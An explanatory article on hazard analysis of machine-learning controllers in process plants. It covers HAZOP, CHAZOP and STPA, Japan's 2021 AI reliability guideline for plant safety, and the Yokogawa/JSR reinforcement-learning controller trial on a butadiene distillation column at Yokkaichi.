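# Published hazard analyses of machine-learning control in chemical, energy and nuclear facilities

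## How plants analyse hazards, and what a learned controller changes

Hazard analysis is a structured search, before operation, for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers in chemical plants, power stations and nuclear facilities analyse much of what they build this way, including the computers that open and close valves. For most of the practice's history, engineers wrote the rules those computers followed. A learned controller instead gets its rule for choosing actions from data, or from trial and error on a simulator. Some learned controllers have run only in simulation, while others have moved valves in working plants. In a small, scattered literature, engineers report what they found when they searched such systems for hazards. Their vocabulary comes mostly from HAZOP, CHAZOP and STPA, three methods that predate these controllers.

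### The layers of a plant

At the bottom lies the process itself, the vessels, pipes and pumps with material moving through them. Sensors measure its temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and valves change them. Between the sensors and the valves sits the distributed control system (DCS), the conventional computer system that runs the plant's control loops and operator screens. A loop is usually a short formula. It takes the error *e*, the gap between a measured value and its target (the set point), and computes a valve position *u*:

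*u* = *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t*

An engineer picks the two constants, so anyone who knows them and the history of the error can calculate the valve's next position.

Many plants have a supervisory optimizer above the loops. It changes their set points, perhaps every few minutes, to save energy or make more product, but doesn't move the valves directly. Operators watch the screens, answer alarms and can switch a loop to manual. The safety instrumented system is separate from all of this, with its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. Engineers call its individual functions interlocks or trips. Every layer also depends on things outside the computer. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers the electricity and instrument air, and the heat, damp and electromagnetic interference around the hardware.

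The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) point out that running a plant constantly tests its ordinary control equipment, while a safety-related system may have to act only rarely. A fault in the safety system can therefore go unnoticed. This is why engineers consider the demand rate, which is how many times a year the process calls on a safety system to act. If a new controller raises the demand rate, accidents can become more frequent even though the interlocks are unchanged. Suppose an interlock fails once in every hundred calls. If the process calls on it once in ten years, the accident it guards against should happen about once in a thousand years. If a poorly performing new controller raises that to one call a year, the accident should happen about once in a hundred years.

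The layers also have to stay separate. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, describes two water tanks on an offshore platform. The level controller on one had become unreliable, so the staff let the overflow pipe hold the level instead. Crawley calls this a flawed approach because it turned a protective device into a controller. During a later upset, water in a shared vent line sealed off the air, a vacuum formed, and a tank collapsed.

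A learned system can replace a control loop, where it moves valves, or the supervisory optimizer, where it changes set points. In either role it can run in advisory mode, where it proposes settings and a person decides whether to enter them, or in closed-loop mode, where its output goes to the plant without a person approving each action. Advisory mode is often the safe choice, but it works only if the operator has the time and information to recognise a bad proposal, so a hazard analysis of an advisory system has to cover the operator too.

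### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the process. Crawley traces it to 1964, when a division of the British chemical company ICI applied method study, a technique for questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. ICI tried out the full method on a boiler plant in 1968. Its engineers had in mind large continuous plants running at steady state, and other users later extended the method to batch processes, drilling and written procedures. The IEC's international standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) now covers it.

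The New South Wales guidelines describe the procedure in detail. A team of about five to eight people reviews the piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing that shows every line, valve and sensor. The chair is independent of the operator and experienced in the method. The other members know the plant, and include the process engineer, the instrument engineer and the person who will run it. The team divides the drawing into sections called nodes, each usually a length of pipe or a vessel. For each node, the designer explains what it should do, and then the chair takes the team through a set of guide words.

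The team combines each guide word with a process variable to make a deviation. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, lists the usual seven guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. "No" with "flow" gives no flow. "As well as" with "composition" gives contamination, since something is present that should not be. The team skips pairs that mean nothing, such as "no temperature". For each remaining deviation, it works out the possible causes, the consequences and which safeguards are already in place. If the safeguards look too weak, the secretary records an action and who must deal with it. The team does not try to design the remedy in the meeting. After the last guide word, it marks the line as done and moves to the next. At the end, it reviews the drawing as a whole, including start-up and emergency shutdown.

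Pasman and Rogers (2016), in *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse*, estimate that a HAZOP study occupies a team of at least five people for one to eight weeks, depending on the size of the plant, and is repeated perhaps every five years. They also list known weaknesses: teams miss scenarios and grow complacent, and the method represents human error poorly.

HAZOP's dependence on design intent is its important feature for learned controllers. A deviation is a departure from what the designers intended, so the team must first know that intent. Primatech notes that no universal standard specifies what a statement of intent should contain, and warns that an incomplete one leads to missed scenarios.

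### CHAZOP

A computer HAZOP, or CHAZOP, applies the same questioning to the control system. The team goes element by element through a diagram of signals, cards, processors, software and power supplies instead of pipes. For a signal, for example, they ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, late or frozen at its last value. They then trace the fault's effects on the plant.

The New South Wales guidelines justify the extra study on the grounds that computers fail in different ways. Several signals may pass through a single input/output card, and if the card fails, the plant loses all of them. An ordinary HAZOP can easily miss this because it tends to examine one valve or one sensor at a time. The guidelines' remedies include two independent systems, or hard wiring for the most important circuits. The guidelines also list hazards other than broken hardware, such as a safety function specified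 badly at the design stage, poorly thought-out software changes, and voltage spikes when the power returns after an outage.

How closely a HAZOP should examine the computer system is a matter of judgement. *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, a chapter in the third edition of *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice*, distinguishes an "enhanced" HAZOP, which gives the computer some added attention, from a CHAZOP proper, which examines the whole computer system. By Crawley's account, the guide gained its chapter on computer control only in 2008, forty years after the boiler-plant trial. Under the New South Wales guidelines, however, a plant's HAZOP is not complete until its programmable systems have had a CHAZOP or something equivalent. By that standard, a HAZOP that treats a learned controller as a box on the drawing, without such a study, is incomplete.

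### STPA

In their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs carried sensitive sensors to detect touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which the software requirements did not mention. The software therefore registered a landing and shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. STPA treats such harmful interactions between working components as failures of control.

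The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses that matter to the people concerned, such as injury or lost production, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The list of hazards should be short, usually no more than seven to ten, and should not name components. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives three for a nuclear plant: it releases radioactive material, it operates outside its limits, or it shuts down. Shutdown is included because the owners lose generation, so analysts using STPA can count a needless trip as a harm, whereas many safety studies would count it as a success of the safeguards.

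Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between people and equipment. In Thomas's chemical plant example, it extends from the corporate manager through the control-room operator to the maintenance crew. Each controller in the diagram has a control algorithm, which selects its actions, and a process model, which is its representation of the plant's current state.

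The analysts then consider four ways each control action could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command when the plant needs it, give it when it should not, give it too early, too late or out of order, or sustain it for too long or too short a time. An unsafe control action is any of these combined with the conditions that make it dangerous. Pasman and Rogers, who come from the HAZOP tradition, write that the four queries "guarantee completeness", which seems too strong. The queries cover every form a bad command can take, but they don't ensure that the analysts have thought of every condition in which a command would be bad.

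The fourth step of STPA identifies loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action could occur or why a safe one might not be carried out. The feedback may be false, the process model may no longer match the process, the algorithm may lack a rule, or the valve may stick after the command is sent. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more scenarios than the older methods in every comparison they know of, but Leveson devised the method, so their report is not independent evidence.

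### One level controller, three analyses

The following example is the author's illustration. It describes no real plant, and its numbers are round ones for the sake of the arithmetic.

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Liquid collects at the base, where steam-heated tubes boil part of it back up the column and a draw-off line removes the rest. One controller sets the steam and draw-off valves to hold the liquid level at 2.0 metres. The tubes begin to run dry and overheat below 1.7 metres, and liquid starts to climb into the column well above 2.3 metres.

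A HAZOP team takes the base of the column as its section and "more level" as the deviation:

| Section | Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column base and draw-off line | More level | Draw-off valve sticks shut; level gauge reads low | Liquid climbs into the column, damages the trays and may leave with the vapour at the top | High-level alarm; interlock that shuts off feed and steam | Confirm that alarm and interlock have their own gauge |

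A CHAZOP team looks at the electronics behind the two valves:

| Element | Failure | Effect on control | Consequences | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output card that carries both valve signals | Card loses power | Springs close both valves at once, and the controller can no longer correct the level | Feed keeps arriving, boiling stops, liquid drains down the column and the level climbs | Card-fault alarm; the same interlock | Move one valve to a separate card |

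The STPA analyst lists the controller's commands. One unsafe control action is opening the draw-off valve further while the true level is below 1.7 metres. The hazard is that the column operates outside its temperature limits.

In the loss scenario, the gauge calculates the level from the pressure of the liquid above it, using *h* = Δ*p*/(*ρg*), where *ρ* is the density of the liquid and *g* is gravity. Engineers calibrated it for a liquid of 600 kilograms per cubic metre. The plant then runs a heavier feed, the density at the base rises to 750, and the gauge reads a quarter too high. When the true level is 1.65 metres, the gauge shows 2.06, which is above the set point of 2.0, so the controller opens the draw-off valve. The level settles only when it has fallen to 1.6 metres, where the screen shows 2.0 but the tubes are partly dry. Every component has worked as specified, and a spare gauge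 of the same type would also read high.

A good HAZOP team would quite possibly have found this too, under "less level". The methods overlap more than their advocates tend to admit, but each makes certain things easier to find. HAZOP examines the process section by section, which helps analysts find physical consequences. CHAZOP examines the elements of the control system, which helps them find shared hardware. STPA examines control actions, which quickly leads them to commands that are wrong for the situation even though nothing has failed.

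### What changes when the rule is learned

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually on a simulator, to maximize a numerical reward. If such a controller replaces the one in the example, the column, valves and tubes stay the same. Most of the HAZOP also stays the same, because liquid that climbs into the column does the same damage whatever moved the valve, but the analyst's access to the reasons for a command changes.

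The most familiar difficulty is that a learned controller may meet conditions outside its training range, the operating conditions represented in the data or simulator. If the simulator in the example contained only liquid of 600 kilograms per cubic metre, the heavy feed is outside that range. The old loop would also go wrong with this feed, but an engineer could use its formula to predict exactly how. Training determines what a neural network does in the situations that came up during training. In other situations its output may or may not be sensible, and an analyst can't tell which from the training score or the reward. The simulator therefore needs its own analysis, since any error in it can pass into the controller.

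A learned controller is also trained to maximise a reward function, which may not capture everything its designers intend. For example, an obvious reward for holding a level at 2.0 metres is *r* = −(*h* − 2.0)². Levels of 1.7 and 2.3 metres both give a reward of −0.09, so the training algorithm treats them as equally bad, even though the lower level dries out the tubes. An engineer can add a penalty for low levels, but must then choose its size, and the controller will trade it off against everything else in the reward. In HAZOP terms, the system now has two statements of intent, the designers' own and the reward function. A team that looks for deviations from what the designers intended may never examine the reward function.

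A learned controller is also harder to review. A person can check the lines of a conventional interlock or sequence, such as one that closes the draw-off valve when the level falls below 1.7 metres, but no particular weight in a neural network represents that rule. Reviewers can check the network's output for any single situation, but not for all of them. A controller that reads ten sensors, with each reading sorted into only ten bands, has ten billion possible input combinations. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take nearly four months, and would still ignore the order in which the readings arrive.

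Model predictive control, which plants have long used, shares a weakness with learned control. Its optimizer relies on a process model that engineers fitted to plant tests, and that model can be wrong outside the test conditions. But an engineer writes down the objective and the limits, and a reviewer can read them. Designers can also put written limits on a learned controller, such as how far or how fast it may move a valve, and a reviewer can check those limits line by line even when the controller itself cannot be checked that way.

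A learned controller creates different problems for each of the three methods. In a HAZOP, "control loop fails" is a stock entry in the column for causes, and teams usually picture a single valve driven fully open or shut. A learned controller that commands several valves can put all of them in positions that are individually plausible but jointly bad, which the stock entry does not prompt teams to consider. A CHAZOP still covers the same cards and cables, but its list of elements must also include the training data, the simulator and the file of weights. Retraining modifies the software without anyone editing a line of code, so a plant's procedure for managing changes may not catch it. Calculations that assume random failure also fit poorly. Leveson and Thomas object that the older methods require failures to follow a probability distribution, which software failures do not. A trained network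 that responds badly to a certain set of readings will respond the same way every time those readings occur.

STPA works best on the command itself, because the analyst can judge whether opening a valve at low level is unsafe without knowing what produced the command. Loss scenarios are harder to write for a learned controller. Thomas's prompts have the analyst complete sentences such as "Controller control algorithm does not enforce Y because …". The reason is in the code if the rule was written by hand, but for a learned rule it lies in the reward, the data or the simulator. The basic method does not represent these, which is one reason researchers have produced variants of STPA for learned systems. In a network, the control algorithm and the process model may also be one set of weights, so the analyst cannot examine them separately.

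In advisory mode, the STPA diagram includes the operator as a controller with their own process model. An operator who has accepted two hundred good proposals in a row may well accept the next one without reading it. STPA can cover that scenario, which a CHAZOP misses if it analyses the system only as far as the operator's screen.

### What gets into print

Documents about the safety of learned controllers fall into three kinds that deserve different amounts of trust. A full hazard analysis names the system and the method, and gives causes, consequences and safeguards for each section or command. Under the New South Wales guidelines, which set a useful standard, a HAZOP report should identify the team, its qualifications and its guide words. It should also list the events on which the team decided to take no action, which lets an outsider disagree with those decisions.

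A reliability record describes the learned component and may include the conditions its training data cover, its accuracy in tests, and who will monitor it in service. The record depends on a separate hazard analysis, because people must work out which errors would be dangerous before they can say how rare those errors need to be. A reader may get the reliability record without the hazard analysis it refers to.

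Papers of the remaining kind only list safeguards, such as limits on the controller's outputs, the operator's ability to switch back to the DCS, and interlocks that stayed in service. Such a list is useful, but it shows what the engineers provided for, not whether they searched for anything else. If a paper never mentions the heavy feed in the example above, a reader cannot tell whether its authors considered the case and dismissed it or never thought of it.

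Few full hazard analyses of working plants are public. This does not necessarily mean that companies skip them, because many plant HAZOPs are confidential. Under the New South Wales guidelines, the company keeps the complete records for its own use, and for the Department on request, but the report may include only a selection. *Identification of Hazards*, from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), notes that even a company's tools for finding hazards may be confidential. According to Crawley, the actions from a HAZOP could also become discoverable after an incident, which gives lawyers a reason for caution.

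The published record is therefore surely not a random sample. Vendors have a motive to write about successful trials, and university groups can publish everything about a simulated plant because it has no trade secrets. The most complete table in a journal may describe a simulated column, and a company may have a thorough HAZOP of its learned controller that it has never published.

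## Japan's guideline for assessing AI reliability in plants

*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) gives owners of Japanese refineries and chemical plants an official procedure for writing reliability records for machine learning. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, run jointly by the economy ministry, the labour ministry and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency, issued the procedure in November 2020 and revised it in March 2021. Three of its five model uses concern maintenance, such as judging corrosion from photographs of pipes. The other two concern operation, namely spotting early signs of a fault and optimizing a running plant.

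Officials issued the revised guideline as non-binding advice under the Fire Organization Act, with a covering notice, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021). Owners must still meet every statutory duty. The second edition appears to be the latest, although the council promised to keep reviewing the text. Engineers were still building on the guideline in 2024, when the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's session *Machine Learning 1* (2024) included a draft approach for nuclear plants. In their paper on risk, *原子力分野の AI品質に係る基本的な考え方の開発*, Kawai, Onodera and colleagues started from the guideline and looked for a different quick way to grade risk.

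Owners had told the council's interviewers that they could not trust AI with important equipment and would use it only on unimportant equipment. They added that such equipment might not need inspecting at all. Vendors had trouble convincing customers that their products were reliable.

The council took most of its method from the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2020) of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST wrote the guideline for every industry, so it also covers fairness to the people a system affects. The council dropped fairness because plant systems are used to assess equipment, not people. It kept AIST's detailed requirements unchanged, adapted the table for grading risk, and added examples from plants.

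### Quality in use and external quality

The method begins with quality in use, which is what the whole system should achieve for its users. Owners usually state it in words. They then derive the external quality, which is the properties the machine-learning component's output must have for the system to achieve this. Both qualities include risk avoidance, which concerns harm from individual wrong outputs, and performance, which concerns average results over a long period, where single errors matter little.

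In the council's example of operational optimization, a component trained by reinforcement learning proposes operating settings to an operator. Its developers train it partly on a simulator because plant records contain too little data from operation near the equipment's limits. For risk avoidance, the quality in use is that the system does not cause conditions beyond the equipment's safe specifications. The matching external quality is that the proposed settings stay within the range those specifications allow. For performance, the system should raise productivity and shorten start-up, so the component's proposals must improve each by a percentage that the owner and vendor agree on later.

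Several settings can be dangerous together even when each is within its permitted range. An owner who only limits each range may therefore satisfy the external quality while the system fails its quality in use. Writing a better external quality requires knowledge of the process.

### The component, its override and the interlocks

The council's diagram of a plant with machine learning has three parallel paths, each with its own input. On the first, the machine-learning component turns data into an output, which goes to the plant either directly or through a person. The second has an external safety mechanism, which is ordinary software or hardware that monitors the component's output and can limit or overwrite it, for example when a setting falls outside a fixed range or conflicts with another system's result. Engineers must be able to verify this mechanism under the conventional standards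 for safety software. The third has the interlocks and alarms, which work regardless of the component's input, calculations or output.

An external safety mechanism can stop a bad setting before it reaches a valve, but only if its designers foresaw that kind of setting. An interlock acts later, once the plant has begun to go wrong, but nobody needs to have foreseen the cause.

The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes reasons that a component that learns from samples can't realistically be right every time, so owners should not require 100 per cent accuracy from it. They should give it little responsibility for safety and rely on the interlocks, the override and the staff. In the council's slide briefing, *プラント保安分野ＡＩ信頼性評価ガイドライン及び活用事例集について*, officials expected AI mainly to support human judgement for the time being.

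### Setting the level

The owner next decides how strict to be about each external quality. Performance has three levels. AIPL 2 applies when the system must meet a performance target, AIPL 1 when the target is only desirable, and AIPL 0 when nobody has set one yet. The council also applies AIPL 2 when the target is demanding.

Risk avoidance has four levels: AISL 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The decimals show only the order of strictness, not probabilities. They subdivide the range below SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. Functional safety standards grade each safety function from SIL 1 to SIL 4 according to how dependable it must be. At SIL 1, a rarely needed function may fail, on average, between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed.

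If those standards apply to the equipment, the owner normally assesses the SIL of all the safety systems concerned. Otherwise, the owner uses the table below, which combines the severity of a wrong output with the chance that a person will notice it.

| Worst result of a wrong output | Output goes straight to the plant | A person confirms the component's decision | The component only informs a person's decision |
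|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury or many serious injuries; direct damage of 100 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury that needs medical attention; direct damage of 10 million yen or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 |
| Scratches; direct damage below 10 million yen | SIL assessment | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| As above, but the people at risk can easily avoid the harm | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
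| No injury and insignificant damage | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

The owner may lower the level given by the table by one step if the plant has an external safety mechanism that runs constantly and was designed on the basis of a SIL assessment.

If the table calls for a SIL assessment, the owner can carry one out or redesign the system, for instance by adding interlocks or giving people a larger role. The assessment shows how much of the safety task falls to the machine-learning component. If the component needs SIL 2 or higher, the council forbids the design. If it needs SIL 1, it is assigned AISL 1, although the council warns that meeting AISL 1 does not qualify a component for use as a SIL 1 safety function. If it needs no SIL, the owner takes the level from the table, or uses AISL 0.2 if the table gives none.

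In the illustrative distillation column, the heating tubes run dry when the liquid level is low. If this would cost 30 million yen to repair and injure nobody, a learned controller that moves the valves itself would need a SIL assessment. A component that only advises the operator would get AISL 0.2, or 0.1 if an external safety mechanism blocks proposals to drain the column further when the level is low.

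The choice of column therefore matters a great deal and depends on how the owner describes the operator's job. A system whose operator approves every proposal without reading it formally belongs in the right-hand column, but the plant behaves as if the output went straight to the valves.

The table also leaves out frequency. The council cautiously treats every wrong output as likely. But an owner may count independent interlocks when judging severity, and if they rule out injury and direct damage, the level can drop to AISL 0. The table doesn't include how often the new component will trigger those interlocks, so a component that raises this demand rate tenfold gets the same level as one that doesn't change it, unless a SIL assessment accounts for the difference.

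### Internal quality

Internal quality covers how developers build, test and maintain the component, and it has three levels. AISL 0.1 or AIPL 1 requires Level 1, AISL 0.2 or AIPL 2 requires Level 2, and AISL 1 requires Level 3. If the two grades require different levels, the higher one applies, with one exception. An ambitious production target can therefore require more careful development than the safety grade alone would.

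AIST divides internal quality into eight headings. Sufficiency of requirement analysis means developers have worked out every situation the component will face. Coverage for distinguished problem cases means they have planned data for the risky situations, including combinations. Coverage of datasets means they have collected enough data for each case, and uniformity of datasets means cases appear in the data about as often as they do in service. The last two conflict because plant upsets are rare, so a representative sample contains few of them. The stricter-result rule applies to every heading except uniformity, which has separate levels for risk avoidance and performance.

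Correctness of the trained model means that it gives the right answers on the developers' own data. Stability means that it should respond to new inputs much as it does to similar inputs in the training set. This helps near the edge of the training range but offers little assurance far outside it. Reliability of underlying software systems covers the ordinary code, and maintainability of qualities in use means preserving the other three qualities as the plant ages and its products change.

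At Level 2, developers must in principle test the most important risk factors in pairs. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen test cases can include every pair. These tests may miss a hazard that arises only when three factors combine, so at Level 3 developers choose a standard of coverage to suit the risk, which may mean testing factors in threes.

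For operational optimization, the council also advises developers to verify the simulator fully, test a reinforcement-learning component before it enters service, and update the model when equipment or procedures change. They should limit the model's output range, since pushing a plant towards an optimum can make it less stable. They should also confirm that raw materials, such as types of crude oil, stay within the expected range. In the distillation example, that check could have detected the heavy feed that caused the level gauge to give a false reading.

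### What the HAZOP has to supply

*Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's summary of the 2021 changes, lists the link with older methods first. It names HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts identify the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. The revised guideline uses the results of such a study at two points in the assessment.

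An owner can skip a new SIL assessment and go directly to the severity table, even for equipment under the functional safety standards, if a recognised method has already confirmed that the plant is safe. The Liaison Council gives three examples: the HAZOP found no dangerous scenarios, it found some but none that the machine-learning system starts or passes on, or the plant has a sufficiently reliable automatic shutdown. The owner may still need to carry out a SIL assessment, depending on the result from the table.

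The other is the choice of row in that table. When setting severity, the owner must consider the results of the HAZOP or FMEA, but may not use results that lack adequate justification. The council compares this grading to the hazard and risk assessment in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, but adds that following the guideline does not amount to complying with the standard.

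So the HAZOP has to establish what a wrong output would do to the plant, how badly it could hurt people and which safeguards protect against it. The owner also has to use other methods to identify hazards from failed hardware, faulty conventional software, operating procedures and cyberattack, all of which the council excludes. A CHAZOP covers much of this. The AI assessment examines why a component might give a wrong output: insufficient or biased data, a poor simulator, a badly fitted model, or a plant that has changed since training.

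Some hazards do not belong clearly to either the AI assessment or the HAZOP. The council has owners assess each machine-learning component separately, so if two components push the same column in opposite directions, the HAZOP team has to find the conflict. The heavy feed needs both studies. The AI assessment can show that the training data contain no such feed, and the HAZOP can show that a low level damages the tubes, but somebody has to connect these findings.

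A worse problem is that a HAZOP that predates the component will contain no scenario in which the component causes harm, because nobody on the team asked about it. An owner could mistake that omission for a finding that the component is safe. The council's demand for justification provides some protection. The council also requires owners to manage the changes that come with a new component, but it leaves the method to other guidance.

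The AI assessment requires its own structured hazard analysis only at Level 3, the highest level. Developers must then carry out an engineering analysis such as STPA or a fault tree, which works back from an accident to combinations of causes. At Level 2 they must analyse the risks with "a certain level of completeness in terms of engineering", which leaves the method open. The council expects its example optimizer to receive AISL 0 to 0.2, so risk avoidance would require no more than Level 2. A component that needs no SIL because the interlocks suffice gets AISL 0.2, even where a wrong output could kill. This is reasonable if the plant's own hazard analysis shows that the interlocks suffice.

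### The shared record

With the revision, the ministries published seven completed records that cover all five model uses. Two concern operational optimization, one from ENEOS and Preferred Networks and one from Yokogawa and JSR. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency reported that use of the guideline had grown since 2020 but gave no figures.

The record is the most useful part of the scheme. An owner can ask for AISL 0.1 and AIPL 2, and the vendor can look up what those levels require instead of arguing each point again. Developers must meet every requirement at the chosen level or explain why it does not apply, so a later reader can challenge the exclusions. Plant engineers, who know about heavy feeds and sticking valves, also have to check that the list of operating conditions is complete.

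But a high level means that developers have done more work. It does not directly measure how often the component errs or how much harm an error does. The Liaison Council says that owners cannot make a whole plant safe with the guideline alone. Even if a vendor meets every requirement at the level the owner requested, that level may be too low because the HAZOP missed a scenario. Anyone relying on such a record should also ask for the HAZOP behind it and check whether the HAZOP team knew what the component would control.

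## The distillation column at Yokkaichi: assessment before the trial and the record since

One of the seven records that the ministries published in 2021 covers a distillation column at Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR prepared the record, in which they described a learned controller that advised an operator. Ten months later, the controller was setting two of the column's valves without anyone approving its moves, and the plant's owner says that it still does. The case therefore offers a rare chance to compare what an assessment covered with what the plant then did.

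The same column has belonged to ENEOS Materials since April 2022, when JSR sold the business to ENEOS.

### Two valves and one level

Butadiene reaches the column mixed with other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature, so small disturbances can spoil the separation. As Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains, a fluctuating liquid level can lower the product's quality. The column takes heat from steam and from waste heat. Steam is expensive, so operators want to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the level steady, and they have two valves to do this. Rain or snow can change the air temperature so suddenly that valve settings that worked well no longer do.

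The operators adjusted these valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

The plant already had model predictive control and conventional PID loops, which calculate a valve position from the difference between a measurement and its target. Engineers had tried and failed to automate the two valves with these tools. Yokogawa (2022) wrote in its announcement of the trial that PID control can't deal with several outside disturbances at once, and that predictive control handles rapid vaporization and large changes in material composition poorly.

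ENEOS Materials chose this job because people were still doing it manually. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, told Control Global's audience at a Yokogawa users' conference that the company did not want to replace loops that already worked well. That policy seems sound, but it also means that if someone switches the learned controller off, there is no automatic loop to take over the two valves.

The controller's name, FKDPP, stands for Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. Takamitsu Matsubara of the institute says it finds a robust way to control a plant in few learning trials, even with many sensors and valves. Its developers first applied it to a simulated vinyl acetate plant. In 2019 they tried it on a training rig in which water runs through three tanks and the controller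 has to hold the level in the lowest one, and in 2020 they ran it on a simulation of an entire plant. Of the earlier tests Yokogawa lists, only the water rig used physical equipment, so moving to a column full of flammable hydrocarbons was a big step.

### What the 2021 record covers

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, condenses the record into a few slides. The companies set two functional requirements: the controller should do what operators did by hand, and it should save more energy at the same product quality by adjusting more finely than they could.

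The system uses inputs including the amount of feed, the temperature and the amount of product to calculate settings for energy-saving operation. It shows these settings to the operator, who judges from experience whether they are appropriate and decides what to do. The companies note on the last slide that the system runs for reference and that people decide whether to use its values.

The goals follow the guideline's pattern:

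| Type of goal | Quality in use | External quality |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | The system does not cause operating conditions beyond the equipment's allowable safety specifications | The output stays within a range that corresponds to those specifications |
| Risk avoidance | The output is stable under various conditions | The "prediction accuracy" of the operating parameters stays at or above a certain level |
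| Performance | The column uses energy more efficiently than before | The proposed settings keep an energy-efficiency indicator above a certain level |

The limit on the output range is the strongest item here because a reviewer can check it without understanding the controller. However, it closely follows the guideline's model example, and the difficulty is in choosing the limits. Safety specifications apply to the column's pressures and temperatures, while the controller's outputs are valve settings. To set limits on the valves, engineers have to work out how each valve position affects the column in every condition it may meet. A position that is harmless on a warm day may not be on a cold one. With two valves, they also have to rule out bad pairs of settings. The summary contains neither the limits nor the reasoning behind them.

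The goal of stable output is less clear, because the companies' summary doesn't define the right answer against which accuracy would be measured. If the right answer is whatever the operators did in the same situation, a perfectly accurate controller would imitate them and save no more energy than they did. If it is what the operators should have done, someone has to establish that separately. In either case, the phrase "a certain level" is too vague to show what the goal requires.

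The developers trained the controller on simulator data and tested it on a year of data from the real column. This was good practice, because a year covers all the seasons and real data can reveal errors in the simulator. But recorded data can't fully test a controller. Suppose the level was falling one January night and the operator closed a valve slightly. Engineers can feed the controller the readings up to that moment and see what it would have proposed. If it would have opened the valve instead, they can't tell what the column would have done next, because the later readings result from the operator's move. Such a test catches proposals that are erratic or plainly wrong, but not a series of plausible moves that slowly brings the column to a bad state. At this stage, the engineers could check for that only in the simulator, whose errors the controller may have learned.

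The summary also contains no goal for recognising conditions outside the training range. ENEOS and Preferred Networks set such a goal for their optimizer, the other optimizer among the seven cases. In *スマート保安事例集*, the economy ministry's casebook on projects it subsidised in the 2020 fiscal year, Yokogawa and JSR describe a reinforcement-learning algorithm's ability to cope with situations outside past experience as an innovation. This ability is plausible for situations that the simulator contained, or ones very like them, but it is only a hope for others, where a warning that the column had left the training range would have been useful.

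The summary also doesn't include the AISL or AIPL that the companies chose, so a reader can't tell how strict the assessment was. In the diagram of safeguards, the boxes for the external safety mechanism and the interlocks contain only the template's stock examples. JGC, another company in the set, replaced the stock example with the actual mechanism, its existing corrosion calculation.

Some of this may be in the completed form, which the ministries published separately. The Japanese edition of the summary, *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), gives the title of the collected forms as *信頼性評価実用例実施記録（7例）*. According to a survey report for the economy ministry (METI), *令和２年度新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業（プラントIT化促進に向けた調査）報告書* (2021), the forms were due to go online that March with English translations. On 30 March the Fire and Disaster Management Agency told the prefectures that the related materials were on the ministries'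 joint site. Three searches did not find the completed form. The gaps described above are therefore in the summary, and the assessment itself may have been fuller.

### From advice to control

The trial ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The controller operated in closed-loop mode, sending its output to the valves through the plant's DCS without an operator approving each setting. The 2021 summary, however, describes advisory mode, and the companies' accounts of the trial and the years since mention no reassessment under the guideline for closed-loop mode.

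The companies had planned this change. In the casebook, they describe operation on reference values as a stage in the project and automatic control as its final aim. The 2021 summary therefore fairly describes an intermediate stage. Reading it as the safety assessment for the 2022 trial would be a mistake, and the companies don't cite it as one in their announcement.

Under the guideline's table, whether a reassessment would have made any difference depends on how much harm a wrong output could do. If the worst result was scratches and minor damage, closing the loop would have raised the requirement from AISL 0.1 or 0.2 to a SIL assessment or a redesign. If the interlocks ruled out injury and all but insignificant damage, the level was AISL 0 in both modes, and JSR could have closed the loop without changing it. Which case applies depends on what the column's HAZOP established about the interlocks,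 which the companies have not described.

The change of mode also affects who should review the system again. Under the guideline's division of roles, which METI reproduces, a plant's environment and safety staff review the interlocks and the external safety mechanism during design, and the test results later. If those staff reviewed a design in which an operator vetted every setting, their review did not cover the design that ran in January 2022.

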